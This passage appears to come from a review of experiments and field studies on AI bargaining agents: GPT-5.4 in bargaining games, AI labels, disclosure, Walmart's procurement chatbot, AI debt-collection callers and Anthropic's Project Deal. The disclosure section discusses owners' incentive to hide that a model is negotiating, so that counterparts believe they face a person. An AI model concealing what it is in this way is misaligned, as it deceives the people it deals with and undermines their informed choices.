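| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Unfair opening offers (below 50) that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered GPT-5.4 3.5 points less than they offered each other, but they accepted unfair offers from the model and from people about equally often. Linking the model's earnings to another person cut refusals from 18 to 3 but had no clear effect on the average offer. Fu and colleagues suggest that people refused less because refusing an unfair offer now hurt another person, while those making the opening offer were in too strong a position to give up points for a stranger.

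The drop in refusals is less certain than the percentages suggest. Each person decided on about five opening offers, so a few stubborn people could account for many of the 18 refusals. The drop is still statistically significant after correcting for repeated decisions by the same person, but the evidence is weaker (p below 0.05 instead of below 0.001).

The lower offers to GPT-5.4 may also have been a good strategy. In a separate test, the researchers made every possible opening offer to the model 100 times. It accepted 30 points in 62 percent of the trials and 38 points in 98 percent. When it refused, it usually offered 60, which is worth 36 to the first player. A person who would accept that counteroffer would therefore earn about 61.5 points on average by opening with 38, compared with 57 by opening with 30 and about 50 by offering an equal split. The participants' average offer of 38.2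 was close to the best choice against GPT-5.4. Opening offers fell over the ten rounds in all three conditions, which suggests that people were learning what the other side would accept.

### GPT-5.4's offers and refusals

GPT-5.4 received the rules of the game but no instructions on strategy. It opened with 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds, far above the equilibrium offer of 16 and close to what people offered each other. This was a sensible opening against people. Refusing could earn a person at most 40 points, because the whole pot is worth only 0.4 × 100 = 40 to the second player in stage two. People still refused about one in seven of the model's opening offers when no other person's money was at stake.

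People accepted nearly all of GPT-5.4's offers in the later rounds, so it could probably have offered less by then. It had no memory of earlier rounds, so it couldn't learn this from them.

In a separate exercise, the researchers asked the model to explain its openings. One typical answer reached the right threshold through faulty reasoning. It said that a person who refused could at best get all 100 points in stage three, which would be worth 16. But the second player could do better in stage two, where a payoff of up to 40 is possible. The threshold is 16 only because a first player who thinks ahead would insist on 60 of the 100 points in that stage. The two calculations happen to give the same number with these discounts, but would differ with most others.

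The model did worse when it had to answer an offer. Its counteroffers averaged 58 points in one condition and 59 in the other, close to the equilibrium offer of 60. But if it offers 58, it keeps 42 points, which are worth only 16.8 in stage two. In 40 of 41 cases, the model had just refused an offer worth more than its counteroffer would bring. For example, if a person offers 30 and the model counters with 60, it turns down 30 points for the chance of getting 16.

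People sometimes give up earnings to punish greed. All 18 people who refused the model's opening offer would have earned less from their own counteroffer than from the offer they refused, compared with 11 of 15 in the human pairs. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but it follows almost automatically from the fact that the model usually offered 40, which no counteroffer can beat, so it isn't evidence that people were more eager to punish a machine. People reported less anger and disappointment with GPT-5.4 than with human opponents, and fewer of them said they had retaliated against unfair offers.

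### What the label does on its own

GPT-5.4 also played differently from a person, so the Osaka experiment can't show how much of the difference came from knowing that it was a machine. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated this effect by using only human players. They had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three and labelled each player "Human" or "AI" on the other players' screens. Players did not see their own label.

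Groups of three divided 12 points per round, and any two players could make a deal that left the third with nothing. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of 72.5 pence per round, about 18 percent less than the 87.9 pence earned by those labelled Human. When people labelled Human faced one opponent with each label, their opening proposals gave 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Smaller shares accounted for about 71 percent of the gap, and being left out of deals accounted for the rest.

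In groups told that the AI players were acting on behalf of a person, the gap was 14.8 pence instead of 16.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Osaka, a human beneficiary did not make people's opening offers more generous either. An owner who sends a model to bargain should therefore not expect better offers just because the other side knows that a person will get the money.

The evidence on refusals is less consistent. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected unfavorable offers from an AI more often than the same offers from a person. They also cite a 2022 study by Erlei and colleagues in which many people gave up money to bargain with a human instead of an AI. Shoppers, however, may defer to a machine. In scenarios that Shen and Jin tested in 2024, consumers changed their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm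 because they thought its prices were better informed. This would help a shop's bot but wouldn't matter in a game where both sides know the size of the pot.

### Disclosure

If labelling a counterpart as a machine lowers what people offer, its owner has a reason to hide the label. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, measured the effect of hiding it. In their main experiment, 2,905 people made decisions in five economic games. ChatGPT could make one player's decisions, but that player still received the money. The researchers had collected its decisions in advance from an early version, so nobody bargained with it live.

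In an ultimatum game over 10 units, people offered 4.81 units when a person would answer and 4.53 when ChatGPT would. The lowest offer they would accept was slightly higher when it came from ChatGPT (4.17) than from a person (4.12). In a game that requires trust, 74 percent sent money when a person would decide what to send back, compared with 62 percent when ChatGPT would. Neither previous use of ChatGPT nor letting participants tailor it to their preferences significantly reduced the effect.

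When participants could not tell whether ChatGPT was deciding for the other side, they behaved as they did toward people, although they expected others to use it often. They were slightly more willing to hand their own decisions to ChatGPT when the other side would not find out (41 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent when it would).

People can recognize a model more easily when it has to write. A separate group of 647 raters generally could not tell ChatGPT's choices from people's, but when they also read the reasons given for each choice, they did better than chance in four of the five games. ChatGPT's reasons tended to be more technical. Later models can write more naturally, so that result is probably out of date.

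Disclosure can have a far larger effect outside the laboratory. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, a study of debt collection by Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), cites a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues with sales calls for loan renewals. An AI caller did as well as proficient human callers, but its success rate fell by 80 percent if it began by saying it was an AI. A likely reason for the larger effect is that a customer can hang up, while a player in a laboratory experiment has to go on to the next decision.

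An owner who does not disclose the use of a model benefits from the other side's mistaken belief that they are negotiating with a person. The law may also forbid this nondisclosure. Dvorak and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires transparency about AI-generated content. They recommend adding measures that raise trust, such as rigorous independent testing, because disclosure alone made people behave worse toward ChatGPT.

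### Bots that bargain for companies

Suppliers who know they are dealing with a bot also respond to its manner. *Brave new procurement deals* reports three experiments in which business students and professional negotiators played suppliers and a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer. When the chatbot was instructed to be competitive, it got larger discounts and better payment terms in less time. When it was instructed to be collaborative, the suppliers trusted it more, were happier with the outcome and were more willing to deal with it again. A company that uses a competitive bot might therefore lose some of the extra discount when it next needs the same supplier.

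The chatbot that Walmart uses with its suppliers, made by the California company Pactum, has much less freedom. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, managers decide in advance which trade-offs are acceptable, such as a discount in return for earlier payment, and the chatbot then presents alternatives to a person at the supplier. The article describes the outcomes as deterministic, with no surprises. Pactum's *Capture savings* similarly advertises that the customer sets the limits before launch and that anything outside them goes to the customer's staff. Because the chatbot follows programmed rules, its results are not evidence of what a language model would achieve if it chose its own offers.

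Most of the published results come from people with a stake in the system. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, described the first trial in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2022. DeWitt was a Walmart vice president. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) quotes the article's main figures. In a three-month pilot with Walmart Canada, the chatbot reached a deal with 64 percent of the suppliers it approached, compared with a target of 20 percent, and took an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5 percent of the spending under negotiation and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. The deal rate later rose to 68 percent.

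Later savings figures are higher but hard to reconcile. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* quotes a Pactum press release that gives an average of 3 percent, while MIT Sloan Management Review gives 7 to 10 percent. Walmart had extended the system to more countries and larger suppliers, so all three figures may be correct for different purchases. None of them is compared with results from similar suppliers who bargained with a human buyer.

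The figures on suppliers' opinions have similar problems. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* cites a Bloomberg report that about 75 percent of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human, and Pactum gives 82 percent for a campaign about payment terms. Pactum also states in its press release that 83 percent found the chatbot easy to use, but in the survey that MIT Sloan Management Review cites, 67 percent found it easy and 83 percent liked being able to make a counteroffer. Someone may have attached the 83 percent to the wrong question.

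Even if the opinion figures are accurate, many of these suppliers had never been able to bargain with a human buyer at Walmart. Van Hoek and colleagues explain that about a fifth of the company's more than 100,000 suppliers had standard terms that nobody usually negotiated, because hiring buyers to do it would have cost more than it brought in. For these suppliers, the chatbot replaced a fixed contract. Some got earlier payment, better terms for ending the contract or a chance to sell more in return for concessions.

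This makes the system useful for Walmart even if it bargains worse than a skilled buyer would. If it saves 1.5 percent on a $50,000 contract, Walmart gains $750, which might not cover a buyer's time, but running the program costs very little. Walmart also loses little when a negotiation fails, because suppliers who refuse keep their old terms.

Companies have since given such systems more authority. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's AI can agree on restocking terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement. A case study from the Thunderbird School of Global Management on the two companies' pilots mentions difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships, which the deal rates and savings don't measure.

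Shoppers can haggle with bots. Fu and colleagues mention Nibble, which bargains over prices with customers of the online fashion retailer ASOS, but they give no results and do not say whether it follows a script. FishBargain, a bot on Xianyu, uses a language model to write its messages but not to set its prices, and the only figures on its success come from its developers.

### Calls to people who owe money

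The strongest field evidence comes from a Chinese consumer lender that used both AI and human callers to collect overdue payments. Choi and colleagues analyzed the company's records from 2021 to 2023. The AI callers followed a four-stage script, sorted each borrower's reply into one of seven types, and spoke in a synthetic voice that people easily recognized as artificial.

The AI caller could bargain only over the deadline. It usually asked for payment within two hours. If the borrower wanted more time, it extended the deadline to the end of the day, but never later. If a reply fitted none of the seven types, for example because the borrower was shouting, it moved on to its closing words. Human callers also had templates but could depart from them.

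For some larger debts, the company randomly assigned an AI or a human to call during the first days, and humans took over all unpaid cases on the sixth day. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers. The gap shrank to 2 points by the tenth day and 0.8 points by the thirtieth, but barely narrowed over the following 11 months. Borrowers whom an AI had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments.

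The lasting gap is small, but a lack of skill alone doesn't easily explain it. When the first call came from an inexperienced human or on a weekend, the company also collected less at first but made up the difference within a few days. Hearing from a machine may have made people take the debt, or the lender, less seriously.

The company left debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with AI callers permanently, while humans took over slightly larger ones by the sixth day. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below and just above this limit, which should otherwise be alike. The AI callers were 9 points behind after a month and still about 5 points behind after a year. The gap was larger for borrowers with poor credit, who probably need more than a reminder. Part of the gap may come from human callers phoning two to four times as often during the first 25 days.

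In the first call they answered, borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on an AI than on a human caller, but their conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter on average. They were also 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI that they would pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. The researchers suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. Borrowers owed the money to a company whichever caller they spoke to, so having a human beneficiary in the background was evidently not enough to remove the difference.

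AI callers were also less cost-effective than human callers after the humans' pay was deducted, except on small debts, where the two were about equal. That calculation excludes the costs of recruitment, training and software development.

A language model could answer replies that the script had no category for, but it might also concede too much. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models conceded more than human negotiators, and added modules for planning and for judging decisions to correct this. The lender's script could not concede too much because it could not offer anything beyond midnight. Better conversation also would not necessarily make a promise feel more binding.

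### Agents that trade for their owners

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), language models bargained on behalf of both buyers and sellers. For a week in December 2025, 69 of the company's employees used a marketplace on Slack to trade belongings such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Their agents then posted offers, haggled in free text and closed deals without consulting them. Each employee had $100 to spend, and they exchanged the actual goods afterwards. Claude had dealt directly with customers in Project Vend, the company's office shop, but in Project Deal people judged only the results.

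The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market that did not count. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know about this difference.

Opus got better prices than Haiku as both seller and buyer. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are 12 to 13 percent of the average price of $20.05. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals than those with Haiku.

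Instructions made less difference than the choice of model. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in the interview. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay significantly less. A seller might therefore gain more by setting a high asking price than by telling the agent to bargain hard, at least in a market among coworkers.

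Afterwards, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (favored one side) to 7 (favored the other), with 4 meaning balanced. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku, though some complaints of unfairness in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference was not significant.

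Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. If they had chosen by flipping a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. Participants may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

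Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realize that they are worse off. The participants were employees who volunteered, and their company made both models, so they may have been unusually forgiving judges. But they could compare four results side by side. Outside the experiment, people normally see only one result, which for the seller of the folding bicycle would have been the $38.
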